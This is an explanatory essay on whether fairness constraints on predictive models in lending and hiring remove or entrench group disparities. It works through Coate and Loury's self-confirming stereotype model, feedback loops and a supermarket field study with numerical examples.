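# Do fairness constraints on AI predictors remove group disparities or entrench them?

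## What is a corrective objective, and how does a predictor change the people it judges?

Banks, employers and universities use statistical predictors to decide whom to lend to, hire or admit. A predictor is a formula, usually fitted by machine learning to records of past cases, that turns what an institution knows about an applicant into a score. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay the loan or do the job well. The institution selects everyone who scores above a cut-off, called the standard or threshold. One social group often has a lower selection rate (the share of its members who are selected) than another. A corrective objective is a constraint or penalty added to the predictor's goal to reduce such differences.

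Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, that most methods for pursuing a corrective objective treat the population as fixed. But being refused a loan affects a borrower's circumstances differently from being approved, and both borrowers may apply again. Whether a corrective objective closes a gap or merely hides it depends largely on what happens to people between one decision and the next.

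### One bank, two groups

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, compared with 40 in group B. A group's qualification rate is the share of its members who would succeed if selected, so the rates here are 60% and 40%. The bank earns 1 unit on every repaid loan and loses 2 on every default. At first it follows an unconstrained policy, a decision rule that serves its own goal with no fairness requirement. Since fewer members of group B repay, a given credit score is weaker evidence of creditworthiness for them, and the bank earns most by holding group B to a higher standard. The first two rows below show the result, and the last two show what would happen if the bank lowered group B's standard.

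| Group and standard | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unconstrained | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 80% | 20% | 32 |
| B, unconstrained | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 12 |
| B, at A's standard | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 44% | 80% | 20% | 8 |
| B, lower still | 36 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 56% | 90% | 33% | −4 |

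The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the bank selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects. Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity instead requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the last two as alternatives to demographic parity.

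The unconstrained policy fails all three. Applying group A's standard to group B satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but leaves a selection gap of 12 points. The lowest standard satisfies demographic parity and breaks the other two. (Equal opportunity and equalized odds coincide here only because the credit score is equally informative in both groups. If it were noisier for group B, equal true positive rates would generally come with unequal false positive rates.)

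Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity would forbid even a perfect predictor. Suppose 60 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 40 in an equally large group B. A bank that knew this would approve exactly those people, and so violate parity. The objection is sound if the 60 and the 40 are simply facts about the applicants, but weaker if earlier refusals helped to produce them. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) describes a bank that lends only to the wealthy. Its decisions are highly accurate because wealthy people can fall back on other income, but people from poorer families never get the loan that might have changed their position.

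A corrective objective can take two mathematical forms. As a hard constraint, the bank maximises profit subject to a gap of zero. As a weighted penalty, it maximises

profit − λ × gap,

where λ is the price the bank puts on each percentage point. Hold group A's standard fixed and take the gap in selection rates. The three standards for group B then give total profits of 44, 40 and 28, with gaps of 26, 12 and 0 points. At λ = 0.1 the bank changes nothing. At λ = 0.5 it picks the middle standard and leaves 12 points of the gap in place, and only above λ = 1 does it go all the way to equal selection. A penalty therefore buys as much correction as its weight pays for.

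Neither form specifies which group's standard should change. The bank could also reach equalized odds by holding group A to group B's stricter standard, which would cut group A's approvals from 56 to 40. The bank would earn 40 units in total either way.

### The second round

A year later the same 200 people apply again, and the bank has kept its unconstrained policy. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use lending as a running example, in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. If repayment adds 50 points and default takes off 100, group A's average score rises by 16 points and group B's by 6, mostly because fewer people in group B had a loan to repay. Last year's selection gap therefore contributes to this year's score gap. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions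 change the people or data its next decisions depend on.

Pagan and colleagues sort such loops into five types, based on which part of the decision process the decision alters. Three channels matter most for group gaps.

People change their effort in response to the rule. In group A, a creditworthy applicant has an 80 percent chance of a loan and an uncreditworthy one has a 20 percent chance, so being creditworthy raises the chance by 60 percentage points. In group B, it raises the chance by 50 points, so people have slightly less reason to clear old debts or train for a steadier job. Applicants may also put effort into raising their scores without becoming more likely to repay, which does not increase the qualification rate.

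The decision also changes a person's later prospects, whatever that person intended. The movement in credit scores is one example, and interest rates are another. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may still lend, but at a higher rate, which makes default more likely.

Finally, the decision determines what data exist. The bank retrains its predictor on 86 loans, 56 from group A and 30 from group B. It has no record that 16 of the people it refused in group B would have repaid. Data that include outcomes only for the people who were selected are called selective labels. In the bank's data, group B's borrowers repaid 80 percent of their loans and group A's repaid 86 percent, but only 40 percent of all applicants in group B and 60 percent in group A would repay. The bank therefore could not have filled in the table above from its own files. It can check demographic parity by counting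 approvals, but equal opportunity depends on outcomes it never sees. The bank gets even less data if discouraged people stop applying. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers, who may stop using them, so that the companies then collect speech mainly from native speakers.

A single decision can help a group through one channel and hurt it through another. Suppose the bank applies group A's standard to group B in the first round. Being creditworthy now raises a group B applicant's chance of getting a loan by 60 percentage points instead of 50, so the incentive to qualify is stronger. The bank also makes 14 more loans to group B, of which eight are repaid and six end in default. Under the assumed score changes, the group's average score rises by 4 points instead of 6. The bank also gains 14 extra records about a group it knew little about.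 The change is progress if measured by incentives alone, but a small setback if measured by credit scores alone. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on such feedback loops and found that the loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias.

### What it means to remove a gap

To judge whether a constraint "removes" or "entrenches" a disparity, we need to test separately whether the gap in selection rates closes, whether the gap in qualification rates closes, and whether the gains would last if the constraint were lifted.

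Demographic parity in the example passes the first test on the day it takes effect, with 56 approvals in each group. But the qualification rates are still 60 and 40 percent, and without the constraint the bank would return to approving 30 people in group B. The constraint has removed the disparity if the qualification gap shrinks over the years until the bank would select both groups equally without it, and has entrenched the disparity if the gap stays or widens under equal selection. In the second case, only the constraint hides the disparity. Many cases will fall in between, with part of the gap permanently closed.

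The third test comes from economics. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether the gains that affirmative action brings to minority workers can last without the policy becoming permanent. They concluded that a temporary programme can have permanent effects if it breaks down the negative stereotype behind employers' discrimination, but that if employers still hold the stereotype, the gains last only as long as the programme.

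None of the three tests covers later welfare, meaning a person's income, debt and credit record. The gap between groups in later welfare can change independently of what the tests measure. The lowest standard in the table gives loans to 20 people in group B who will default on them. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

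The third test also depends on the idea of an equilibrium, a state that reproduces itself. Suppose the bank believes that 40 percent of group B is creditworthy and sets its standard accordingly, and that this standard encourages just enough people for 40 percent of the next cohort to become creditworthy. The bank's belief is accurate, and nobody has a reason to act differently. The equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose a good year lifts the rate to 44 percent. If the following cohorts come in at 42 and then 41 percent, the rate is returning to 40 and the equilibrium is stable. If they come in at 48 and then 53 percent, it is unstable. A temporary constraint can do lasting good in such a system only if a better stable equilibrium exists and the constraint moves the group far enough that the system settles there instead of sliding back.

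Machine-learning researchers study a similar circularity under the name performative prediction, in which predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, *Performative Prediction*). A model is performatively stable when it fits the data that arise from its own use, so that retraining on those data gives the same model back. A stable model can still be unfair, because it can fit data that contain a large gap between groups. Stability is also not rare. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that suitably regularized retraining converges even when the model's influence is very strong, provided that some part of the target lies beyond that influence.

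### Prejudice, noisy signals and self-confirming beliefs

The oldest economic explanation for why a bank or an employer treats two groups differently is prejudice. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, employers dislike hiring Black workers and will give up profit to avoid it. Kenneth Arrow later objected that less prejudiced firms should earn more and drive the others out. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes later models in which prejudice survives because job search is costly for workers. Coate and Loury note that where prejudice is the cause, regulation has to continue until tastes change or competition drives out the prejudiced firms.

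Statistical discrimination means using group membership to judge an individual because information about that individual is incomplete. It does not require any dislike of the group. The theory's two founding articles describe different mechanisms, although economists often cite them together.

In Edmund Phelps's model of 1972 an employer sees a test result that equals a worker's true skill plus random error. The best estimate of skill is a weighted average:

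estimated skill = w × test result + (1 − w) × group average,

where w is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variance of skill and the variance of the error. The noisier the test, the smaller w becomes, and the more the employer falls back on the group average. Take two groups with the same average skill of 50 and the same variance of 100. If the error variance is 25 in group A and 100 in group B, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5. A result of 70 then leads to an estimate of 66 for a member of group A and 60 for a member of group B. At a result of 30 the order reverses, with estimates of 34 and 40.

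Later writers took up this noisier-signal version. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) pointed out that Phelps himself mostly assumed that Black applicants had lower average ability and that the test was *more* reliable for them. They found the second assumption unappealing because evidence on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam, suggested the opposite. They also denied that the noisier-signal version explained economic discrimination, because both groups earn 50 on average when employers pay each worker a wage equal to their estimated skill.

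That changes if the employer uses a cut-off. If it hires everyone with an estimated skill of at least 60, it hires about 13 percent of group A and about 8 percent of group B, because group B's noisier test results rarely move an estimate far from the average. With a cut-off of 40, group B would do better, at 92 percent against 87. So two equally qualified groups can be selected at different rates, and a better test would close the gap. But the groups may not stay equally qualified. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes an extension by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers choose how much to invest in their skills. Investment is proportional to w, so group B in this example would invest five-eighths as much as group A.

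Arrow's model of 1973 does without any difference in the test. Firms pay a cost to find out whether a worker is skilled, and competition pushes their profit to zero, so the wage for skilled work is

wage = value of skilled work − testing cost ÷ share of the group believed skilled.

Suppose skilled work is worth 100, the test costs 20 and unskilled work pays 30. If firms believe that 80 percent of a group is skilled, they offer its skilled members 75, so acquiring the skill gains a worker 45. If they believe that 40 percent is skilled, they offer 50 and the gain is 20. Suppose also that in both groups, 80 percent of people could acquire the skill at a cost below 45, and 40 percent at a cost below 20. Then either belief comes true, and two groups with identical abilities can end up in different equilibria because firms expect more of one than of the other. The low expectation is a self-confirming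 stereotype, meaning a belief about a group that leads firms to treat the group in a way that makes the belief true.

A better test alone would not raise the low group's wage to 75 as long as the belief and the behaviour reinforce each other, but a temporary intervention that changed both might do so permanently. Fang and Moro point out a problem in Arrow's version: an unskilled worker in a skilled job ends up with nothing, so no unskilled worker should accept one. Coate and Loury avoided this by fixing wages and letting employers decide only who gets the better job, based on a noisy signal.

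## How can a prediction make two identical groups unequal?

Coate and Loury start with two groups of workers who have the same abilities and many employers who dislike neither group. Every worker can do a basic job but would prefer a better one, which brings an extra reward ω (omega). An employer gains x_q when it gives the better job to a qualified worker and loses x_u when it gives it to an unqualified one.

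Workers move first. Each decides whether to become qualified, for instance by working hard at school or learning good work habits. The cost of doing so differs from person to person, but the spread of costs is the same in both groups. G(c) is the share of people whose cost is no more than c. Workers are then randomly matched with employers. An employer cannot observe whether an applicant is qualified, only the applicant's group and a score θ (theta) between 0 and 1, which might come from a test, an interview or a trial period. Qualified people tend to score higher, and the score is equally informative in both groups, so no gap can arise from one group having a noisier test, as in Phelps's model.

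### The employer's standard

Before looking at the score, an employer believes that some share π of the applicant's group is qualified. It does best to offer the better job if

x_q ÷ x_u ≥ [(1 − π) ÷ π] × [f_u(θ) ÷ f_q(θ)].

Here f_u(θ) and f_q(θ) measure how common the score θ is among unqualified and qualified people. The right-hand side is the odds that this applicant is unqualified. Its first bracket gives the odds for the group as a whole, and the second adjusts them for the score. The left-hand side is the highest odds at which the gamble is still worth taking.

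High scores are more typical of qualified people, so the odds that someone is unqualified fall as the score rises. The rule therefore gives the job to everyone who scores at or above a single standard, s*(π). An employer with a lower opinion of a group sets a higher standard for that group.

### The worker's reason to qualify

For a worker who expects to face the standard s, the benefit of qualifying is the reward multiplied by the improvement in the chance of getting it:

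β(s) = ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)].

F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the shares of unqualified and qualified people who score below s. Their difference, F_u(s) − F_q(s), is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which was 60 percentage points for group A and 50 for group B in the bank example. People qualify if their cost is at most β(s), so the group's qualification rate is G(β(s)).

The incentive to qualify is strongest at a middling standard. Suppose that 99 percent of qualified people and 81 percent of unqualified people reach a standard of 0.1. Qualifying adds only 18 points to a person's chances, because most people get the job anyway. If 75 and 25 percent reach a standard of 0.5, the gain is 50 points. If 19 and 1 percent reach a standard of 0.9, the gain is again 18 points, because hardly anyone gets the job. The gain is largest when the standard is set at the score that is equally common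 among qualified and unqualified people. Lowering a standard encourages effort if the standard is above that score and discourages it if the standard is below, so a rule of equal selection can raise or lower a group's effort.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A belief leads to a standard, the standard creates an incentive, and the incentive produces a qualification rate. The belief confirms itself if that rate equals the belief:

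π = G(β(s*(π))).

The same equation applies to both groups. If it has only one solution, the groups end up alike. If it has several, employers can hold one belief about group A and another about group B, and experience will confirm both.

Coate and Loury prove that several solutions can exist without unusual assumptions. Suppose the score is continuous and nobody can qualify for free. Each standard is the best choice for an employer with a particular belief about the share of a group that is qualified. If a larger share would qualify than the employer believes at one or more standards, the equation has at least two solutions above zero. This must happen when the reward ω is large enough, or when the employer's gain from a right decision is large enough relative to its loss from a wrong one. Zero is also a solution, because employers who think nobody in a group is qualified give nobody in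 it the better job, and then nobody in it has a reason to qualify.

Fang and Moro argue that multiple solutions exist because each person who qualifies also improves employers' opinion of everyone else in the group, but isn't rewarded for that improvement. They call the low outcome a coordination failure.

Coate and Loury test which equilibria are stable by letting employers set each year's standard according to the previous year's qualification rate. They argue that an unstable equilibrium is unlikely to sustain discrimination, because small misperceptions would upset it. In the case they illustrate, three equilibria are stable, with employers believing that the qualification rate is high, low or zero.

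### A test with three results

Coate and Loury also use a simpler test whose only results are pass, unclear and fail. Only qualified workers can pass, and only unqualified workers can fail. In their example, 70 percent of qualified workers get an unclear result and the rest pass, while 20 percent of unqualified workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1. The employer gains 2 from a right assignment and loses 7 from a wrong one.

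Employers select every worker who passes and reject every worker who fails, so they only have to decide what to do with workers whose results are unclear. Accepting these workers is worthwhile if at least seven in nine of them, or about 78 percent, are qualified. In a group of 100 workers, half of them qualified, 35 qualified workers and 10 unqualified ones get unclear results, which is exactly seven in nine. Employers therefore accept workers with unclear results from groups they believe to be more than 50 percent qualified, and reject them from groups they believe to be less than 50 percent qualified.

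Now let employers believe that 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are qualified.

| Per 100 workers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers who pass | 24 | 9 |
| Qualified workers with an unclear result | 56 | 21 |
| Unqualified workers with an unclear result | 4 | 14 |
| Unqualified workers who fail | 16 | 56 |
| Share of unclear results from qualified workers | 93% | 60% |
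| Whom employers select | Pass and unclear | Pass only |
| Selection rate | 84% | 9% |
| Employers' profit | 132 | 18 |

In group A, a qualified worker is certain to get the job and an unqualified one has a 20 percent chance. Qualifying is therefore worth 0.8, and since workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 80 percent of the group qualifies. In group B, a qualified worker has a 30 percent chance and an unqualified one has none, so qualifying is worth 0.3 and 30 percent qualify. Both rates match what was predicted for each group, although the groups started out identical.

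An auditor who compared these predictions with outcomes would find no error. Sixty percent of group B's unclear results come from qualified workers, and accepting them at that rate loses money. Employers also know the group's true qualification rate, so they don't lack data about the people they refuse, as they would with selective labels. Coate and Loury point out that it is a mistake to attribute the gap to the group's inherent limitations, because the employers' own standards help produce it.

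Hardly anyone gains from the low belief. Net of the cost of qualifying, the average payoff is 0.52 for members of group A and 0.045 for members of group B. Employers also earn far less from group B. Coate and Loury show that, generally in their model, the higher of two self-confirming beliefs is better for both workers and employers.

Both beliefs in the example are stable. If employers start with a belief of 45 percent, they reject unclear results, and the actual rate in the next cohort is 30 percent. If they start with a belief of 55 percent, the next cohort's rate is 80 percent. The example lacks only the trap at zero, because employers select workers who pass, regardless of what they believe about the group.

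A more accurate test helps, but only a much more accurate one removes the trap. Suppose only 40 percent of qualified workers get an unclear result. If employers reject unclear results, 60 percent of the group now qualifies. But an unclear result is also stronger evidence that a worker is unqualified, so employers would need to believe that 64 percent of the group is qualified before accepting one. Employers who believe the figure is 60 percent therefore keep rejecting unclear results, and their belief stays correct. If only 20 percent of qualified workers get an unclear result, the low belief is no longer self-fulfilling, and only the 80 percent belief remains.

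Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, applied the model to machine learning. An institution updates a classifier each round, using many features of each applicant instead of one score. They prove that if some rule classifies everyone in every group correctly, there is only one equilibrium with a qualification rate above zero, and in it every group reaches the highest rate the reward can support. They add that this condition rarely holds in practice. A single rule may recognise qualified people less reliably in one group than in another, for example because referees describe competent men and women differently. People in the first group then have less reason to qualify, even if the rule doesn't use group membership.

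### Why one employer cannot break the pattern

Suppose one employer starts accepting unclear results from group B. Out of every 100 group B workers, it now selects 30 qualified and 14 unqualified ones, which turns a profit of 18 into a loss of 38. Its leniency barely changes anyone's behaviour, because workers choose whether to qualify before they know which employer they will meet. If there are 100 employers of equal size, the value of qualifying rises from 0.30 to 0.305. Coate and Loury conclude that either employers must act together or the government must step in. In this example, just over 40 percent of employers would have to accept unclear results from group B. Qualifying would then be worth more than 0.5, over half of group B would qualify, and the remaining employers would profit from doing the same.

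The argument assumes many employers. Coate and Loury note that a single employer who fully understood the situation would test its beliefs by trying different standards. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) studies a designer in that stronger position, who commits to a rule before people decide how to behave. If this designer announced that it would accept unclear results from group B, it might lose 38 per 100 workers on the first cohort, whose choices were already made, but it would earn 132 per 100 on each later one. A company whose predictor served a whole industry could do the same. But if it only retrained on past outcomes, it would keep treating the 30 percent as fixed.

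Coate and Loury's model leaves out some ways a trap might break or harden. All employers share the same beliefs, so optimistic firms cannot drive pessimistic ones out of the market. Wages are fixed. The groups also do not affect each other, and could live on separate islands, as Fang and Moro remark, so group A loses nothing if group B escapes. Fang and Moro contrast this with a 2004 model by Moro and Norman, in which wages adjust and firms need both skilled and unskilled labour. When more members of one group acquire skills, the other group's incentive to do so falls. Identical groups can then specialise in different jobs even if there is only one outcome in which they are treated equally, and their interests conflict. Most models of this kind do not explain which group ends up worse off, and treat it as a matter of history.

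### Evidence from supermarket checkouts

Testing for such a loop in real workplaces is hard, because a manager's low opinion of a group may be a cause of poor performance or a response to it. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, found a setting that largely separates these possibilities. They followed 204 newly hired cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain, over 4,371 working days. The cashiers had six-month contracts and no say over their shifts. A computer program set the schedules, so the same cashier worked under different managers on different days, more or less by chance. The researchers counted as the minority group the 28 percent of cashiers whose names suggested North African or sub-Saharan African origin.

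Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort words into different pairings. Managers got a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names, rather than French names, shared a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent." Two-thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias, and 9 percent showed little or none. The researchers then compared each minority cashier's performance under more and less biased managers, and subtracted the corresponding change among majority cashiers in case biased managers were worse at managing everyone.

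| Outcome | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers of a manager one standard deviation more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | +1 percentage point |
| Time at work compared with schedule | About 0 minutes | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

Apart from the effect on absence, these changes are small, but the true ones are probably larger. Scores on the association test vary a good deal between sittings, and Glover and colleagues estimate that this noise shrinks the measured effects by a factor of about 1.8. Because cashiers are paid only for the time they work, removing manager bias would raise minority cashiers' pay by an estimated 2.5 percent, even before correcting for the noise. After a day with a more biased manager, minority cashiers also scanned more slowly for the rest of the week, so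 they were not just saving their effort for better days.

Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Open hostility does not seem to be the reason. In a later survey, which half of the cashiers answered, minority workers did not report that biased managers disliked them, and said that these managers gave them less of the cleaning work. Minority workers were also slightly less likely to remember a biased manager, and cashiers of all origins scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered.

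On average, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well. But on the few days when minority cashiers worked mainly under unbiased managers, they served about 9 percent more customers than their majority colleagues. Glover and colleagues think the chain may have held minority applicants to a higher standard because it expected them to produce less under its mostly biased managers. That would be statistical discrimination, and it would mean that managers' bias affected hiring through its effect on performance. But they infer this from the performance of people the chain had hired, and they cannot fully rule out that the chain simply preferred majority applicants.

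The result also differs from the model's low equilibrium, in which employers' beliefs are accurate. Bias hid an advantage that minority cashiers had, but even under biased managers they did no worse than majority cashiers. A manager who expected them to be less competent would therefore have been wrong.

### Do people invest less when they expect discrimination?

The supermarket study shows that a manager's attitude can change how hard people work on a given day. In Coate and Loury's model, the damage happens earlier, when people decide whether to acquire a skill. Glover and colleagues say that their design cannot detect this. A cashier had the same skills on days with a biased manager as on days with an unbiased one. They also had no data on who received a second contract. Over six months, the cashiers' average exposure to bias differed too little to reveal effects on their later careers.

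Research on students examines the investment decision more directly. *Anticipated Discrimination and Major Choice* (Lepage, Li and Zafar, 2025) combined transcripts from a large university in the US Midwest with a student survey. Women were less likely than men to study science, technology, engineering, mathematics, business or economics. Those who did had above-average ability and got better grades than men of the same ability. This would make sense if women expected to need stronger evidence of competence in those fields. In the survey, women did expect more discrimination there, and this expectation helped to explain their course choices and intended majors, while men's expectations did not explain theirs. But women expected worse workplace conditions as well as lower pay, so a higher hiring standard may not fully explain their choices. The study also does not show that employers' beliefs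 come true as a result.

Expected discrimination can also increase investment. Lang and Manove (2011), in *Education and Labor Market Discrimination*, start from the fact that Black Americans get more education than white Americans of similar measured cognitive ability, whereas a simple reading of Coate and Loury would predict less. They explain this with a model also based on statistical discrimination. Employers can see a degree much more easily than they can judge ability, so a worker whose ability they would otherwise underrate has more reason to get one. Black workers still earned substantially less than white workers with the same education and test scores. Batistich, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Discrimination and Optimal Mismatch in College Major Selection*, report strong evidence that statistical discrimination influences students' choice of major. In their model,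 Black students may choose harder or easier majors than similar white students, depending on how much employers discriminate.

In Coate and Loury's model, employers cannot directly observe the skill they want, such as good work habits. Expecting discrimination may well reduce people's effort to acquire skills of this kind, as the model predicts. Counting degrees would not reveal this drop in effort, because one group can earn more credentials than another while having less reason to acquire the skills that credentials do not show.

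## When does an equal-selection rule end a stereotype, and when does it confirm it?

In Coate and Loury's model, no single employer can change the standard that group B faces everywhere, but a government can. Most directly, it could order employers to treat workers with the same score alike. Both groups would then have the same incentive to qualify, and employers would soon see them qualify at the same rate. But Coate and Loury doubt that a regulator could enforce such an order, because it would have to see everything the employer knew about each worker. (An automated score is easier to inspect than an interviewer's impression.) A regulator can at least count who got the better job, so they study demographic parity, a rule that every employer must give the better job to the same share of each group.

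Employers may face something like an equal-selection rule even where the law only bans discrimination. Fryer and Loury (2005), in *Affirmative Action and Its Mythology*, imagine an inspector who sees that a firm hired few minority workers but cannot tell whether it turned away qualified minority applicants or received few qualified applications from them. A firm that wants to avoid punishment will therefore set its own target for minority hiring and hire to meet it.

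### When equal selection forces equal qualification

Under the rule, an employer has to choose the two groups' standards together, picking the most profitable pair among those it expects to produce equal selection rates. Workers still respond to the standard they face. The rule succeeds if employers hold the same belief about both groups in every remaining equilibrium.

Coate and Loury's Proposition 2 gives a condition that guarantees this. Suppose a group faces the standard s and its members respond to it, so that a share π = G(β(s)) qualifies. Then

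selection rate = π[1 − F_q(s)] + (1 − π)[1 − F_u(s)],

where the first square bracket is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate. A higher standard affects the selection rate in two ways. It rations the job more strictly, which lowers the rate. It also changes how many people qualify, and if the standard is below the score at which the incentive peaks, raising it makes more people qualify, which pushes the selection rate up.

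An equal-selection rule ends a stereotype when the rationing effect always dominates, so that a higher standard always lowers the selection rate. No two standards then produce the same selection rate, so employers who must select both groups at the same rate have to use the same standard for both. The groups respond in the same way, and employers find them equally qualified. From then on the rule costs employers nothing, and the government can repeal it without changing their behaviour.

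The condition is hard to check directly, so Coate and Loury offer a rule of thumb. An equal-selection rule ends the stereotype if the test reveals little about who is qualified, or if the average worker would not find qualifying worthwhile even under the strongest possible incentive. When the costs of qualifying are spread evenly from zero upwards, the test reveals little enough if the lowest score is less than twice as common among unqualified people as among qualified ones. When costs are exponentially distributed, with most low and a few very high, the limit is about 8.4 times.

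Coate and Loury warn that an equal-selection rule could equalise employers' beliefs by lowering their opinion of group A instead of raising their opinion of group B, and leave both groups worse off.

### An example in which the rule backfires

The example with three test results (pass, unclear and fail) does not meet the condition. Employers gain 2 from a qualified worker and lose 7 on an unqualified one. They select 84 percent of group A, where 80 percent of workers are qualified, and 9 percent of group B, where 30 percent are. These figures and those that follow are illustrations, not estimates of any real labour market.

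Suppose an employer has 900 workers from group A and 100 from group B when the rule takes effect. The cheapest first step is to accept the 35 group B workers with unclear results, at an average loss of 1.6 each. That raises group B's acceptance rate to 44 percent, still 40 points below group A's. The employer can close each remaining point by accepting one group B worker who failed the test, which costs 7, or by rejecting nine group A workers with unclear results, which costs 12.6 because each would have brought in 1.4 on average. It therefore accepts group B workers who failed. The two costs are equal when group A is five times as large as group B, so the employer would make the same choice whenever group B makes up less than one sixth of the workforce.

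Now let π be the share of group B that employers believe is qualified, and let π_l = 0.8 be the share of group A that is. Employers accept every group B worker who passes or gets an unclear result, plus a share α of those who fail. Equal selection requires

π_l + 0.2(1 − π_l) = π + (1 − π)(0.2 + 0.8α),

which gives

α = (π_l − π) ÷ (1 − π).

A qualified worker in group B is now certain to get the job, while an unqualified one gets it with probability 0.2 + 0.8α. Qualifying is therefore worth 0.8(1 − α), or π_l(1 − α). Because costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is also the share of the next cohort that qualifies. Substituting for α gives the new rate, π′:

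π′ = π_l(1 − π_l) ÷ (1 − π).

Employers start from a belief of 0.30, so they accept 40 of the 56 workers per hundred who fail. The next cohort's qualification rate is 0.16 ÷ 0.70, or 0.23. Employers now have to accept a larger share of failures to reach 84 percent, which lowers the rate to 0.21, and it settles at 0.20. By then they accept three in four group B workers who fail. Out of every 100 people in group B, the better job goes to 20 who are qualified, 16 unqualified ones with unclear results and 48 who failed, which adds up to 84. (In the first year the actual figure is about 82, because employers plan with the previous cohort's qualification rate.)

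Coate and Loury call this outcome a patronizing equilibrium. Employers select group B at an equal rate by holding it to a lower standard, which keeps the group less qualified. The selection gap closes, but the qualification gap grows from 50 points to 60. If the government lifts the rule, employers who correctly believe that 20 percent of group B is qualified will again reject its members with unclear results. The group's qualification rate then returns to 30 percent and its selection rate to 9 percent, compared with a selection rate of 84 percent for group A.

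While the rule lasts, group B's average payoff, net of the cost of qualifying, rises from 0.045 to 0.82, above group A's 0.52. It rises because most people in group B get the better job without qualifying for it. Employers used to earn 18 per 100 group B workers and now lose 408. The model assumes that a worker who cannot do the better job is not harmed by holding it, so it may overstate the benefit to group B.

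Equality is also an equilibrium under the rule, but an unstable one. If employers believe that 80 percent of group B is qualified, they accept none of its failures, and 80 percent then qualifies. If their belief slips to 79 percent, the rule obliges them to accept about 5 percent of the group's failures, and the following cohorts qualify at rates of 76, 67, 49 and 31 percent. Without the rule, 80 percent of the next cohort would qualify despite the slip. Coate and Loury state in their Proposition 3 that in a case like this one the patronizing equilibrium is the only stable one.

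### Why the same rule can succeed

Now suppose the better job is worth 0.5625 to workers instead of 1, and employers gain 2 from a right decision and lose only 3 from a wrong one. The test is unchanged. Qualifying is worth 0.45 to workers if employers accept unclear results and 0.17 if they reject them. Employers profit from accepting unclear results from any group they believe is at least 30 percent qualified. So a stereotype can again sustain itself, with 45 percent of group A and 17 percent of group B qualified.

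Under the equal-selection rule, the same formula with π_l = 0.45 gives a qualification rate for group B that rises from 17 percent to just under 30 percent in the first year, to 35 percent in the second, and then gradually towards 45 percent. Once the rate is above 30 percent, employers want to accept group B's unclear results even without the rule. The government can therefore withdraw the rule after two years, and both groups will still end up with a rate of 45 percent. If it withdrew the rule after one year, when the rate is 29.8 percent, group B's rate would fall back to 17 percent.

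The table shows why the two cases differ. It gives the qualification and selection rates that result when employers accept everyone in a group whose result is unclear and a given share of those who fail.

| Share of failures accepted | Reward 1: qualified | Reward 1: selected | Reward 0.5625: qualified | Reward 0.5625: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% | 45% | 56% |
| One quarter | 60% | 76% | 34% | 60% |
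| One half | 40% | 76% | 23% | 69% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 84% | 11% | 82% |
| All | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the higher reward, relaxing the standard at first discourages so many people from qualifying that the selection rate falls. The rate reaches 84 percent at two different standards, so employers can comply with the rule by using a different one for each group. With the lower reward, relaxing the standard always raises the selection rate, so only one standard produces group A's rate of 56 percent. This difference illustrates Proposition 2's condition. The rule of thumb gives the same answer, because the average cost of qualifying (0.5) is more than the strongest incentive under the lower reward (0.45) but less than the strongest incentive under the higher reward (0.8).

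Coate and Loury also mention an intermediate case, in which the rule produces a patronizing equilibrium but still raises group B's qualification rate enough that repealing the rule later would end the stereotype. This happens with a reward of 0.75 and the same gain of 2 and loss of 3.

| | Reward 1, loss 7 | Reward 0.5625, loss 3 | Reward 0.75, loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's qualification rate | 80% | 45% | 60% |
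| Group B's rate before the rule | 30% | 17% | 23% |
| Belief employers need to accept unclear results | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Group B after one year of the rule | 23% | 29.8% | 31% |
| Group B after two years | 21% | 35% | 35% |
| Group B if the rule stays | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| Group B if the government then lifts the rule | 30% | 45% | 60% |

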